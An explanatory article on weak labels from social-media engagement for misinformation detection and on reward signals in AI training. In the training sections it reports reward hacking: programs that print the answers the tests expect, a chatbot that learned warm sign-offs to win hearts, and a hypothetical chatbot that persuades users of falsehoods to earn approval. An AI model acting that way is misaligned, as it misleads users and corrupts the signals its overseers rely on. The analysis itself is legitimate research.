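# Engagement signals as weak labels, and what happens when a trained system can influence them

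## Weak labels, engagement signals and training signals

Machine learning systems learn from labels, which are answers attached to examples, such as "false" for a news story or "correct" for a piece of code. Reliable labels take time and money to produce, so researchers and companies often use weak labels, which are cheaper but known to be wrong some of the time. Engagement signals are a plentiful source of weak labels. They record how people react to an item, including shares, likes, comments, ratings and time spent. Misinformation researchers have used these signals to sort news stories into true and false. AI developers now train chatbots on similar signals, but a chatbot can affect the signals used to train it.

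### One news story and its reactions

Suppose a website reports that a county election office has thrown away 3,000 postal ballots, and 300 accounts share the story in its first afternoon. To check the story, a fact-checker has to call the county, read the records and write up the result.

Verdicts of that kind are scarce even for claims that many people want settled. Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, followed 135 false, misleading or unsubstantiated narratives about the 2022 US midterm elections as they spread on Twitter. Fact-checkers addressed 63 of them. The median fact-check came out four days after the narrative first appeared, and on average 79 percent of posts about a narrative were already online by then. The workforce is small and short of money. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted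 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide in June 2026, after a year in which more than 30 stopped and 10 started.

The reactions of the 300 accounts arrive almost at once and cost the researcher nothing. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,841 posts that volunteers in X's Community Notes programme had marked as misleading. The first comment that corrected the post with a reason or evidence came after a median of 0.1 hours, or about six minutes, while the first volunteer note took 9.7 hours. These figures measure only speed, because the program that identified correcting comments looked for attempts to correct and did not test whether the corrections were right. *Professional and community-based fact-checking show different strengths* (Brandtzaeg, Alvestad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 21 studies, found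 that volunteers tend to be faster than professionals, but readers generally trust professionals more.

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2020) write in *Mining Disinformation and Fake News* that posting, commenting and recommending "bear implicit judgments" about a story. Researchers can record those judgments as labels and use the labelled stories to train a classifier, a program that learns from examples how to label new items. In *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision*, Shu, Awadallah and colleagues (2019) argue that this approach suits news because reactions are abundant and checked examples are few. In one dataset used in *Leveraging Multi-Source Weak Social Supervision for Early Detection of Fake News* (Shu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), journalists and other experts had labelled 606 mostly political stories, and the researchers used reactions to label another 4,104.

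Turning a reaction into a label requires a labelling function, a rule or program that gives an item a weak label or abstains. These functions make mistakes and contradict one another. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) showed in *Data Programming* how to use a label model to combine their votes. This statistical model estimates how accurate each function is and weights its votes accordingly.

A weak label is one kind of proxy, which is something that people can measure and use in place of the thing they care about. Intuition is a poor guide to how good a proxy is. For example, users of X often reply to a post by asking the platform's chatbot, Grok, whether it is true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such queries from January and February 2026. Among the 19,042 posts in their final sample on which Grok gave a true-or-false verdict, it judged 51.4 percent true. If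 those verdicts are right, a rule that marked every questioned post as false would be wrong about slightly more than half of these posts, even though asking the question suggests doubt.

Anyone can now get a verdict from Grok, usually within seconds, but that verdict is another weak label. Slower verdicts are imperfect too. Wack and Warren cite a test by Renault and colleagues in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time, and an earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time. "Trusted labels" should therefore mean only a small set of labels from a reliable process that the system under training cannot affect. These labels can still contain errors, but the system cannot add more.

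### Training by reward

AI developers face the same shortage of checked answers. A language model first learns from large amounts of text. Later, its outputs are given scores, called rewards, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of this training into four steps, which a programming task can illustrate.

1. The model writes several programs for the same task, say eight.
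2. A scorer gives each program a reward. Suppose two of them get 1 and the other six get 0.
3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted program ends up 1.73 standard deviations above the average and each rejected one 0.58 below it.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model so that programs like the two above the average become more probable and programs like the other six become less so.

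If all eight programs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the round. Over many rounds, the adjustments change the model's policy, which is the probability of each output given each input. Whether a program is correct affects training only through the reward, so training reinforces a faulty program with a reward of 1 as strongly as a correct program with the same reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's preferences between answers, train a second model to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as the reward. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". For mathematics and code, developers more often use a verifier, which is a program (or sometimes another model) that checks whether an output is acceptable. It may compare the final answer with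 an answer key or run the code against a set of tests.

For some tasks, a verifier is more reliable than a click, but it can still be wrong. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish an ideal verifier, which always gives the correct reward, from the one developers actually use. The ideal verifier is often too expensive to run or impossible to build, so developers use a cheaper one. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the example of a checker that compares strings of characters and may reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Misinformation researchers would call such a verifier a labelling function and its verdict a weak label.

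### How to measure a verifier's errors

A verifier's true positive rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. Youden's index, written J, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

If a test suite passes 90 of 100 correct programs and 20 of 100 faulty ones, its true positive rate is 0.90, its false positive rate is 0.20, and J, the difference between them, is 0.70. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. When J is 0, the verifier is equally likely to accept good and bad outputs, so its verdict carries no information. When J is below 0, it is more likely to accept a bad output than a good one.

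J also measures how much of a real improvement shows up in the average reward. With this test suite, the average reward is 0.55 when 50 percent of a model's programs are correct and 0.62 when 60 percent are correct. The 10-point improvement raises the average reward by 7 points, which is J times 10.

Real verifiers differ widely on this measure. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

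These figures depend on the batch of outputs as well as the verifier. Suppose the 20 faulty programs that passed the tests all use the same trick of printing the answers the tests look for without computing anything. The tests pass every program that does this and catch every other faulty program. Training rewards the trick, so it becomes more common. If 95 of the next 100 faulty programs use it, the false positive rate is 0.95 and J falls to −0.05, even though the test suite hasn't changed. A developer who measured J only before training would still believe it was 0.70.

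### Three situations

A weak label can be harmless or dangerous, depending on who produces the item and what happens after it is labelled. Three situations matter for comparing news labelling with AI training.

In the passive case, a researcher works with an archive of old posts and the reactions to them. The ballot story and its 300 shares already exist when the researcher writes a labelling function, so the function's labels can't change them. The function may often be wrong, and its errors may be lopsided, for instance if it marks satire as false news. But the errors don't change in response to the labels, so the researcher can estimate the error rates for the whole archive by checking a random sample by hand.

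An archive can be passive in this sense and still contain manipulation. Shu, Awadallah and colleagues point out that social networks include spammers and bots, whose activity is recorded along with everyone else's. Those accounts were trying to influence readers or a platform, not the output of a labelling function written years later.

If a platform uses the labels to decide which stories to promote, the publisher of the ballot story has a reason to change the story, the reactions, or both. It can tone down the headline, or pay for accounts that share the story and leave calm, approving comments. Shu, Zheng and colleagues warn that biased user feedback can easily influence a detector that relies on engagement alone. But the publisher has to guess how the labelling works, and each attempt takes effort or money. The publisher is also an outsider, separate from the classifier, so the platform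 can change its rules without telling the publisher and can ban the accounts.

In the training case, the system that produces the item also learns from the label, which may come from users' clicks, a test suite, or a majority vote among the model's own answers. The system does not have to guess the labelling rule or spend extra resources on attempts, because training already consists of making attempts and scoring them. Even in the small experiments of Egashira and colleagues, the model produced 256 scored outputs at every step. No one has to intend to deceive, because an update that makes rewarded outputs more likely also favours the wrongly rewarded ones.

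A project at Meta first used an engagement signal to make predictions, then used it to train a chatbot. Users of the company's chatbot can put a heart on a reply, which *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explicitly treats as a proxy for satisfaction. The team trained a model on a million past exchanges to predict which replies would get a heart. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained directly for hearts, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the live changes in the rate of hearts.

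The team then made the prediction part of the chatbot's reward. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them from live users. When pushed too far, the training also produced a chatbot that kept closing its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" This habit probably arose because users had often left a heart when they ended a conversation warmly. Warm endings and hearts had only occurred together in the archive, but training made the warm ending a way to get a heart, whether or not the conversation had been useful.

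A system's outputs can affect a signal of this kind in two ways. In selection, training shifts the system toward outputs that the labeller already misjudges, while the labeller stays the same. The programs that print the expected answers are an example, since the tests never change. In labeller influence, the outputs change how the labeller judges. If a chatbot persuades a user of a falsehood and then gets a thumbs-up for accuracy, it has changed the label by changing the user's belief. People are open to both selection and labeller influence. A test suite is open to selection but has no beliefs to change, so the system could influence it only by tampering with the tests.

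### The central question

Some results on noisy labels are encouraging. Ratner and colleagues designed data programming for fixed collections of unlabelled examples. They proved that, under certain conditions, the error of a classifier trained on weak labels shrinks as the amount of unlabelled data grows, at the same rate as it would with more checked labels. Rad and colleagues have a comparable result for training by reward. In their model, as long as J stays above zero, errors in the reward slow learning but don't change its end point.

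Both results depend on how the errors behave. The simplest form of data programming assumes that each labelling function has a fixed accuracy and, given the true answer, errs independently of the others. Rad and colleagues describe the direction of learning for given error rates, and note that in practice the rates may drift as the model changes. The rates do not drift in this way in the passive case, because the items are already in the archive. In the training case, the current policy produces the items, and the labels determine what it produces next.

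The central question is which conclusions about noisy labels, reached for items that don't respond to the labels, still hold when training updates the system that produces the items. The answer depends largely on whether a verifier's errors are related to what an output contains. If they are random, the system can't learn anything from them and the error rates stay the same. But when errors follow a property that the system can produce at will, each round of training can make them more common, and an accuracy estimated from old outputs may no longer apply to new ones.

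## Labelling news from the reactions of users

A researcher who wants to turn 300 shares of a story into a label needs a rule based on a theory of how people react differently to true and false stories. Shu, Zheng and colleagues wrote three such rules in 2020 and used them to train a classifier. Their detection scores are outdated because they come from much smaller language models than today's. But the team tested weak labels both with and without trusted labels, so their work is still a good example of how much each kind contributes.

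The team worked with two collections of news stories and the Twitter reactions to them. GossipCop, which covers celebrities, supplied 3,092 stories with trusted labels and another 6,462 whose labels the team hid. Half of the 3,092 stories were false. The fact-checking site PolitiFact supplied 606 political stories labelled by experts. The team added more political stories from 13 outlets, including the BBC, Sky News and the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik.

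### Three labelling functions

The first function measures how much users differ in tone, because earlier research had found that opinions about false news are more polarised and less often neutral. It uses VADER, a program that scores the sentiment of a text from −1 to 1, on the posts of the users who shared a story. If the standard deviation of the scores is above 0.15, the function labels the story false. For example, if three accounts share the ballot story with posts that score −0.6, 0.1 and 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.45 and the label is "false". If all three users are furious and their posts score −0.70, −0.65 and −0.60, the standard deviation is 0.04 and the label is "true".

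The second function labels a story using the politics of the people who share it. It is based on a proposed link between the bias of news publishers and the truth of what they publish. The team extended this link to readers, assuming that stories shared by more biased users are more likely to be false. To score a user, they compared the interests in the user's past tweets with those of people whose politics are publicly known. They dropped the sign of the score, so that strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing users count the same, and averaged the scores of everyone who shared the story. The function labels the story "false" if the average is above 0.5.

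For the third function, the team assumed that less credible accounts coordinate with one another and so form large clusters. They grouped accounts by their profile data and gave each account a credibility score of 1 divided by the size of its cluster. The function labels a story "false" if the average score of the accounts that shared it is below 0.125. If all those accounts belong to clusters of the same size, the label becomes "false" when each cluster has at least nine accounts. Ordinary users with similar profiles can also form a cluster of nine, and the function gives them the same score as a network of nine bots.

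The team chose the thresholds by trying different values against the trusted GossipCop labels and keeping the most accurate ones. With these, the sentiment function was right 59 percent of the time and the other two 74 percent. Half of the trusted stories are false, so Youden's index (J) is twice the accuracy minus 1, which is 0.18 for sentiment and 0.48 for each of the others. These figures are slightly inflated because the team measured accuracy on the same stories it had used to choose the thresholds.

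The team had too few trusted labels for political news to repeat the search, so they reused the celebrity thresholds. They reported no accuracy for the functions on political news, but their counts suggest a problem. The sentiment function labelled 29 percent of the unchecked celebrity stories false and 75 percent of the political ones, although the political stories came partly from mainstream broadcasters. Political news probably divides its readers whether or not it is true. The functions also could not abstain, so each one labelled a story "true" if it did not meet the function's condition for "false".

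### Training on both kinds of label

The system learns how much weight to give each weak label, instead of simply mixing the weak labels with the trusted ones and training on everything.

1. An encoder, which is a network that turns text into a list of numbers, processes every story. All the labels share this one encoder.
2. Four small networks, called heads, make predictions from those numbers. One head predicts the trusted label, and each of the others predicts the label from one of the three functions.
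3. A label weighting network takes a story's numbers and its weak label and produces a weight between 0 and 1. The training loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels, is the loss on the trusted labels plus the weighted loss on the weak ones.
4. The system computes a trial update of the encoder and heads and measures the resulting loss on a separate set of trusted labels. It adjusts the weighting network to lower that loss, then makes the real update.

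The separate heads let each function have its own pattern of mistakes, while the encoder can still learn from what the functions have in common. After training, the system needs only the encoder and the head for trusted labels to make a prediction from the text of a new story, even if nobody has reacted to it yet.

The table gives results for two encoders: RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and a convolutional neural network (CNN), an older and simpler design. Each cell shows the F1 score, then the accuracy. F1 combines the share of false stories that a classifier catches with the share of its "false" verdicts that are correct.

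| Training labels and method | GossipCop, CNN | GossipCop, RoBERTa | PolitiFact, CNN | PolitiFact, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted only | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Weak only | 0.73 / 0.65 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.33 / 0.60 | 0.33 / 0.60 |
| Both, simply mixed | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
| Both, weak labels combined by Snorkel | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.77 |
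| Both, earlier reweighting method | 0.77 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.82 |
| Both, full method | 0.79 / 0.77 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.82 |

Snorkel is software that combines the functions' votes with a label model.

On celebrity news, RoBERTa did nearly as well when trained on weak labels alone as when trained on trusted ones. On political news, weak labels alone failed, with an F1 of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.60, when guessing would be right about half the time. Two quite different encoders got identical scores, so the labels were probably at fault. Adding these labels to the trusted ones lowered RoBERTa's F1 on political news from 0.78 to 0.73.

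The full method reached an accuracy of 0.82 on the same political stories, but much of that success came from the trusted labels. The team used them to train the main head, guide the weighting network and choose which version of the model to keep. It had also used trusted celebrity labels to set the thresholds. EANN, an earlier detector that the team trained on trusted labels alone, reached 0.81 on PolitiFact, 0.01 below the full method, although its F1 was 0.04 lower. The political test set was a tenth of 606 stories, or about 61, so a single story changes the accuracy in one run by more than 0.01. Averaging three runs helps a little, but the test is too small to show a clear gain in accuracy over EANN.

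The learned weights also give little sign that the system had learned which functions were reliable. On GossipCop, the average weight was 0.85 for sentiment labels and 0.86 for each of the other two kinds, even though the sentiment function's J was less than half that of either of the others. Trusted labels averaged 0.87. The paper presents this order as evidence that the network learned the quality of each source, but the differences are tiny. The network may still have separated good labels from bad ones within each source, which the averages would not show.

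In a separate test that always included trusted labels, the second and third functions added very little to the bias function. Combining all three gave an F1 of 0.79 on GossipCop and 0.78 on PolitiFact, against 0.78 and 0.77 for the bias function alone. Adding trusted labels did more. When their share of the data rose from 2 to 10 percent, the F1 of the earlier reweighting method, fitted with separate heads, rose from 0.73 to 0.78.

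### What a reaction measures

The celebrity thresholds could fail on politics because each of the three functions measures something about the audience rather than the truth of the story, and the two may be much less closely related in one collection of stories than in another. The same is true of simpler signals such as the number of shares.

*The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that shares carry information about truth. The study traced about 126,000 cascades on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, each consisting of an original tweet and the unbroken chain of retweets that followed it. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the claims, and their verdicts agreed at least 95 percent of the time. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. False claims were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted,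 even after the study controlled for the original user's followers, activity and account age.

The difference remained when the researchers removed bots, and fact-checkers' choice of stories did not explain it either. Three students independently judged 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the cascades they agreed on showed nearly the same pattern. The researchers suggest novelty as a cause, since false claims differed more than true ones from what users had recently seen and drew more replies expressing surprise and disgust.

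A retweet is weak evidence that a story is false, even when users are 70 percent more likely to retweet false stories than true ones. If users see every story equally often and half the stories are false, 63 percent of retweets are of false stories. If one story in ten is false, the figure drops to 16 percent, so a function that labelled every retweeted story false would usually be wrong.

A researcher who already knows the size of a cascade probably gains little from looking at its shape. In the 2018 results, false claims also spread through longer chains and reached more people at each step. Juul and Ugander (2021) reanalysed the data in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* and found that size almost entirely accounted for these differences in shape. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander gives the example of a false story and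 a true story that have each reached 100 people. The false story was more likely to get that far, but the two cascades look much alike.

A labelling function based on the length of the reshare chain and another based on its breadth would look like independent evidence, but both mostly measure the size of the cascade. The shape of a cascade is also hard to observe. According to *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024), platforms such as X credit every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to guess who passed the story to whom. The potential for error grows with the size of the cascade.

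Shares also reflect outrage. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, compared reactions to links from trustworthy and untrustworthy news sources. In four Twitter datasets, the odds that a response contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for untrustworthy sources. Outrage is therefore some evidence that a story is false, but it was also associated with more sharing for both kinds of source.

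In an experiment to separate the effects of outrage and truth, the same team showed 730 people true and false headlines, some chosen to provoke outrage, and asked how likely they were to share each one. People were more willing to share the outrageous headlines and about equally willing to share true and false ones. When another 745 people rated headlines for accuracy, they gave the true ones higher ratings on average. So people can have some sense of what is true that their sharing doesn't reflect.

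The Berkman Klein Center's *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), a notice about the study, points out that a user may be angry at an article for containing misinformation, and that a platform's algorithm may still promote the article because of that reaction. A count of angry replies does not distinguish this user from one who believes the story.

The negative tone of a post is a poor proxy for the outrage it provokes. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (2025), a study of Facebook in six countries, found that negative news posts drew less engagement than other posts, especially when they were about politics. This is compatible with the findings on outrage, because the Facebook study measured the tone of posts, while McLoughlin's team measured how people responded.

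Political loyalty also affects engagement. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) analysed more than 10 million posts on seven platforms. News that matched a platform's dominant politics got more engagement, so the same story could look popular on one platform and unpopular on another. The paper also compared posts by the same user, which removes the effect of differences in audience size between users. A user's posts of news from lower-quality sites got more engagement than their posts of news from better sites, even on left-leaning platforms. Like the Twitter and Facebook comparisons by McLoughlin's team, this study rated whole news sites rather than individual stories, so a true story from an unreliable site counted as low quality.

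*Forecasting Political News Engagement on Social Media* (Shivaram, Bilgic and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 60 million tweets by politically engaged users over seven years and found that the most partisan users engaged more with news. This is a problem for the function based on users' political bias, because a true political story may have strongly partisan sharers simply because those users are the ones who share political news.

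People can react only to what a platform shows them, and that can change within a few years, as the title of *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) indicates. A threshold set from 2021 reaction counts could give different labels in 2024 even if readers had not changed.

### Using communities to correct labels

Reactions can also help find mistakes in labels that come from elsewhere. Sharma, Ferrara and Liu (2022), in *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse*, began with about 15 million tweets on COVID-19 vaccines. They listed 1,380 unreliable news sources and 124 reliable ones, and gave a tweet a weak label according to the source it mentioned. This produced labels for about 14,600 cascades.

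Such a label can be wrong because an unreliable source published an accurate article, or because a user linked to a false article to debunk it. When the researchers checked 256 tweets against fact-checks and news reports, they found that 44 of the labels, or 17 percent, were wrong.

The researchers combined two signals to find such errors without checking every tweet. They trained a detection model on the weak labels and noted where it was uncertain or confidently disagreed with a label. They also used retweets to divide users into communities, and noted where a tweet's label did not fit the kind of source its author's community usually shared. If both signals contradicted a label, the procedure reversed it. If the signals conflicted, or the model was uncertain, a person could check the tweet or the researchers could discard it.

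The model alone found 25 of the 44 wrong labels and the communities alone found 20. Together they found 37, so they mostly caught different mistakes. The procedure also flagged 56 correct labels. On the 256 checked tweets, a detector trained on the corrected data had an F1 of 0.82, up from 0.77 with the original labels.

The community signal is not fully independent of the labels, because the researchers classified each community by the sources its members shared, using the same lists that had produced the labels. If a reliable site were on the wrong list, the community that read it would also be classified as unreliable, and would appear to confirm the wrong label. The method is better at finding users who depart from their community's habits, such as someone who links to a conspiracy site to mock it.

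### Labels that do not wait for reactions

A detector that relies on users' reactions can label a story only after it has spread. Shu, Awadallah and colleagues described such a detector in 2019. On a set of 240 political stories, its accuracy was about 0.75 with reactions from the first 12 hours and up to 0.87 with more. More people had seen the false stories by the time those extra reactions came in.

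Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Weakly supervised veracity classification with LLM-predicted credibility signals*, argue that a false story has often done significant harm by the time there are enough reactions to classify it. They also apply this objection to the 2020 system. This is only partly fair, because that system uses reactions to old stories for training and then judges new ones from their text. The delay still matters when a new subject appears, since its vocabulary may be unfamiliar and the labelling functions depend on reactions that take time to accumulate.

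Pastel labels news articles without using reactions. A version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, reads an article and answers 19 separate questions about it. The questions concern signs of low credibility, such as a sensational style, a misleading title or a lack of cited documents, and most come from a list by a web standards group. "Yes" counts as a vote that the article is misinformation, "no" as a vote that it isn't, and "unsure" as an abstention. The Snorkel software then combines the votes without using any true labels.

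The team tested Pastel on four sets of articles, two about politics and two about celebrities, and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false articles. Pastel scored 0.78 on average, while the same language model scored 0.57 when asked directly for a verdict. RoBERTa scored 0.89 after training on trusted labels from the same set as the test articles. When the team trained each system on one set and tested it on the others, RoBERTa fell to 0.46, while Pastel scored 0.75. RoBERTa's lowest score was 0.21, when it was trained on FakeNewsAMT, a political set, and tested on GossipCop. A model trained on trusted labels from one subject can therefore fail on another as badly as thresholds can.

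Pastel depends much less on trusted labels than the 2020 system did. Using true labels to learn the best way to combine the 19 answers raised the average score only from 0.78 to 0.79. The human knowledge came from experts, who had earlier decided what makes an article credible. No single question was essential, since removing the most useful one lowered the score by an average of 1.1 percent.

Pastel still missed 32.8 percent of false articles and wrongly flagged 10.8 percent of true ones, which gives a J of 0.56. On GossipCop it missed nearly half of the false articles and its J was about 0.38, below the 0.48 of the better two functions from 2020, although those had thresholds fitted to GossipCop's own labels. The false articles it missed read like careful journalism, showing an average of 0.9 of the 19 warning signs, compared with 7.6 for those it caught. Leite and colleagues warn that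 malicious writers could learn which signs matter and avoid them, which may be easier than changing how thousands of readers react.

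## Estimating the accuracy of sources without true answers

The team that labelled celebrity news from reactions had trusted labels to check against, so it knew that its three labelling functions were right 59, 74 and 74 percent of the time. A researcher starting on a new subject may have no trusted labels. Data programming, which Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimates the accuracies without them, from how often the functions agree with one another. This works if the functions make their mistakes independently. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the estimates can be badly wrong, and the researcher may be unable to tell from the votes.

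### From votes to a trained classifier

Data programming has four steps.

1. A user writes the labelling functions. Each one looks at an item and votes for one of two answers, coded +1 and −1, or abstains, coded 0. In the paper's main example, the items are sentences that may say a gene causes a disease. One function looks the pair up in a database and votes on a few items with high accuracy. Another applies a rule of thumb and votes on many more with lower accuracy.
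2. A label model describes each function with two numbers. Its coverage is the probability that it votes at all, and its accuracy is the probability that its vote is right. The simplest version assumes that the two answers are equally common and that the functions are conditionally independent, so that once the true answer is fixed, one function's error says nothing about another's.
3. The software finds the coverages and accuracies that make the observed votes most probable, a procedure called maximum likelihood. The true answers are unknown, so for each item it adds up the probability of the votes under both possible answers.
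4. The fitted model gives each item a probability of being +1 or −1, and a classifier learns from those probabilities.

The three news functions can illustrate the last two steps if we assume that their errors are independent and that half the stories are false. The chance that all three vote "false" is 0.59 × 0.74 × 0.74, or 0.323, for a false story and 0.41 × 0.26 × 0.26, or 0.028, for a true one. About 17.5 percent of all stories should therefore get three "false" votes. Different accuracies would give different shares for this and the other seven combinations of votes. Fitting the model means finding the accuracies that give shares closest to those in the archive.

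The same two numbers produce the label. Of the stories with three "false" votes, 92 percent (0.323/0.351) are false, although no single function is right more than 74 percent of the time.

The classifier then trains on the 92 percent probability rather than on a plain "false" label. Its loss for such a story is 0.92 times the loss if the story were labeled false, plus 0.08 times the loss if it were labeled true. Ratner and colleagues call this a noise-aware loss. When the second and third functions disagree, the sentiment function breaks the tie and the probability is only 59 percent, so the story has much less influence on the classifier.

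With these three functions, the estimated accuracies affect how much the classifier trusts each label, but they never change which label wins the vote. The sentiment function gets about a third of the weight of either of the others, but any two functions still outvote the third, so the weighted vote always matches a simple majority. That majority is right about 77 percent of the time.

The classifier can also label items on which every function abstained. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the software, gives the example of a medical sentence about weakness after a dose of magnesium. None of the paper's 33 functions voted on whether magnesium had caused the patient's illness, but a neural network trained on the other sentences gave the right answer.

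### What the theorem guarantees

Ratner and colleagues proved that this procedure works under three conditions.

The label model must be able to reproduce the real pattern of votes and true answers for some choice of the sources' coverages and accuracies. In the simplest version, this requires the sources' votes to be independent of one another given the true answer.

The true label must also be independent of the item's features, given the votes. For news, this means that once a researcher knows the three votes, reading the story would tell them nothing more about whether it is true. This is almost never strictly true. The failure does little harm if the functions' errors are random, because the labels still favour the correct answer on average for every kind of story. Systematic errors are more serious. If the functions usually mark satire as false news, a classifier that reads the text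 can learn to do the same, and training it on more unlabelled satire will reinforce the error.

The last condition is that the final learner generalises, meaning that its expected loss is within a fixed margin of the lowest that a classifier of its kind could achieve on the same probabilistic labels.

If all three hold, quadrupling the number of unlabelled items roughly halves the errors in the estimated coverages and accuracies, which also reduces the part of the classifier's loss that those errors cause. The user does not have to write more functions as the collection grows.

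The theorem is more useful for understanding this rate than for estimating how much data a project needs. The version in the main text assumes at least 2,000 functions, with accuracies between 0.8 and 0.9 and coverages between 0.3 and 0.5. With 2,000 functions, reducing the typical error in the estimated accuracies to 0.01 would take about 40 million unlabelled items. The paper's applications had between 7 and 146 functions, and the news system had three.

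The evidence that the method works on that scale is experimental. On three fact-extraction tasks, the team had earlier used scripts that kept the first label any function gave. Replacing the scripts with data programming raised F1 by 2.34 points on average. At a one-day event, a handful of bioinformatics researchers with no labelled training data wrote functions for finding disease names. In under eight hours, they had a model that scored within 10 F1 points of one trained on hand labels.

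### Why agreement reveals accuracy

In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced the search for the most probable accuracies with a short calculation. The calculation was 170 times faster on average on simple tasks, and it makes the method's logic easy to see.

If each function votes +1 for "false" and −1 for "true", the product of two functions' votes on a story is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average of this product over an archive is the share of stories on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. Anyone can compute it without knowing which stories are false.

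For each function, let *a* be 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. When half the stories are false and the function is equally accurate on both kinds, *a* is the same as Youden's index (J). Multiplying a vote by the true answer gives +1 if the vote is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the average result is *a*. Multiplying two functions' results on the same story gives the product of their votes, because the true answer appears twice and its square is 1. If the functions' errors are independent, the average of this product is the product of the averages, which is the product of the two *a* values.

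For the news functions, the *a* values are 0.18, 0.48 and 0.48, so the three pairs should have these average products:

- sentiment and bias: 0.18 × 0.48 = 0.086
- sentiment and credibility: 0.18 × 0.48 = 0.086
- bias and credibility: 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.230

A researcher who sees only the products can work backwards to each function's accuracy. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of the sentiment function's *a*, 0.032. The square root is 0.18, which corresponds to an accuracy of 59 percent. The same steps give 0.48, or 74 percent, for each of the other two functions. Two functions would not be enough, because they provide only one product for two unknowns.

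The square root can be positive or negative. Three functions that were right 41, 26 and 26 percent of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three. Fu and colleagues choose the sign by assuming that the sources are better than guessing on average. If that assumption is wrong, the label model gets the answers backwards, and more data won't fix it.

The calculation can also handle classes of unequal size. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give a version that uses J in place of *a*. With votes coded 0 and 1, the covariance of two votes, which measures how far they rise and fall together, equals the product of the two sources' J values and *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of items in one class. If 10 percent of stories are false, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for equal classes, so the covariance between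 the same two sources is about a third as large. Because *p* is unknown, the calculation needs a fourth equation, which comes from how all three votes vary together. This version still assumes independent errors, and every source must have a J above zero.

### When functions share their errors

The second and third news functions could easily make the same mistakes. A large group of committed partisans with similar profiles would score as both biased and clustered, which would push both functions toward "false" whether or not the story was true.

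The table shows how the calculation's estimates change as these two functions share more of their errors. In every row, the true accuracy is 74 percent for each of the two and 59 percent for the sentiment function, whose errors are independent of theirs.

| Agreement between second and third functions | Average product of their votes | Estimated accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of sentiment function | Estimated chance that three "false" votes are right | Actual chance |
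|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62% (independent errors) | 0.23 | 74% | 59% | 92% | 92% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 89% | 56% | 99% | 85% |
| 100% (identical errors) | 1.00 | 100% | 54% | 100% | 80% |

The method overestimates the accuracy of functions that make the same errors. Functions that always err together never contradict each other, so the formula treats them as perfect. It underestimates the accuracy of the sentiment function, the only independent check on the other two, because that function disagrees with them when they are wrong. As the other two share more errors, the labels become more confident but less accurate.

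In the middle row, the votes have exactly the same distribution as those of three independent functions with accuracies of 56, 89 and 89 percent. No amount of unlabelled data can separate the two cases. Ameur and colleagues likewise conclude that, with three AI judges, a limit on how much the judges' errors depend on one another has to come from outside their votes, for instance from human labels. In one of their simulations, the average error of an estimate made without labels rose from 0.0085 to 0.0343 as the dependence grew. The average error stayed below 0.01 when the estimate also used human labels for a random 10 percent of items.

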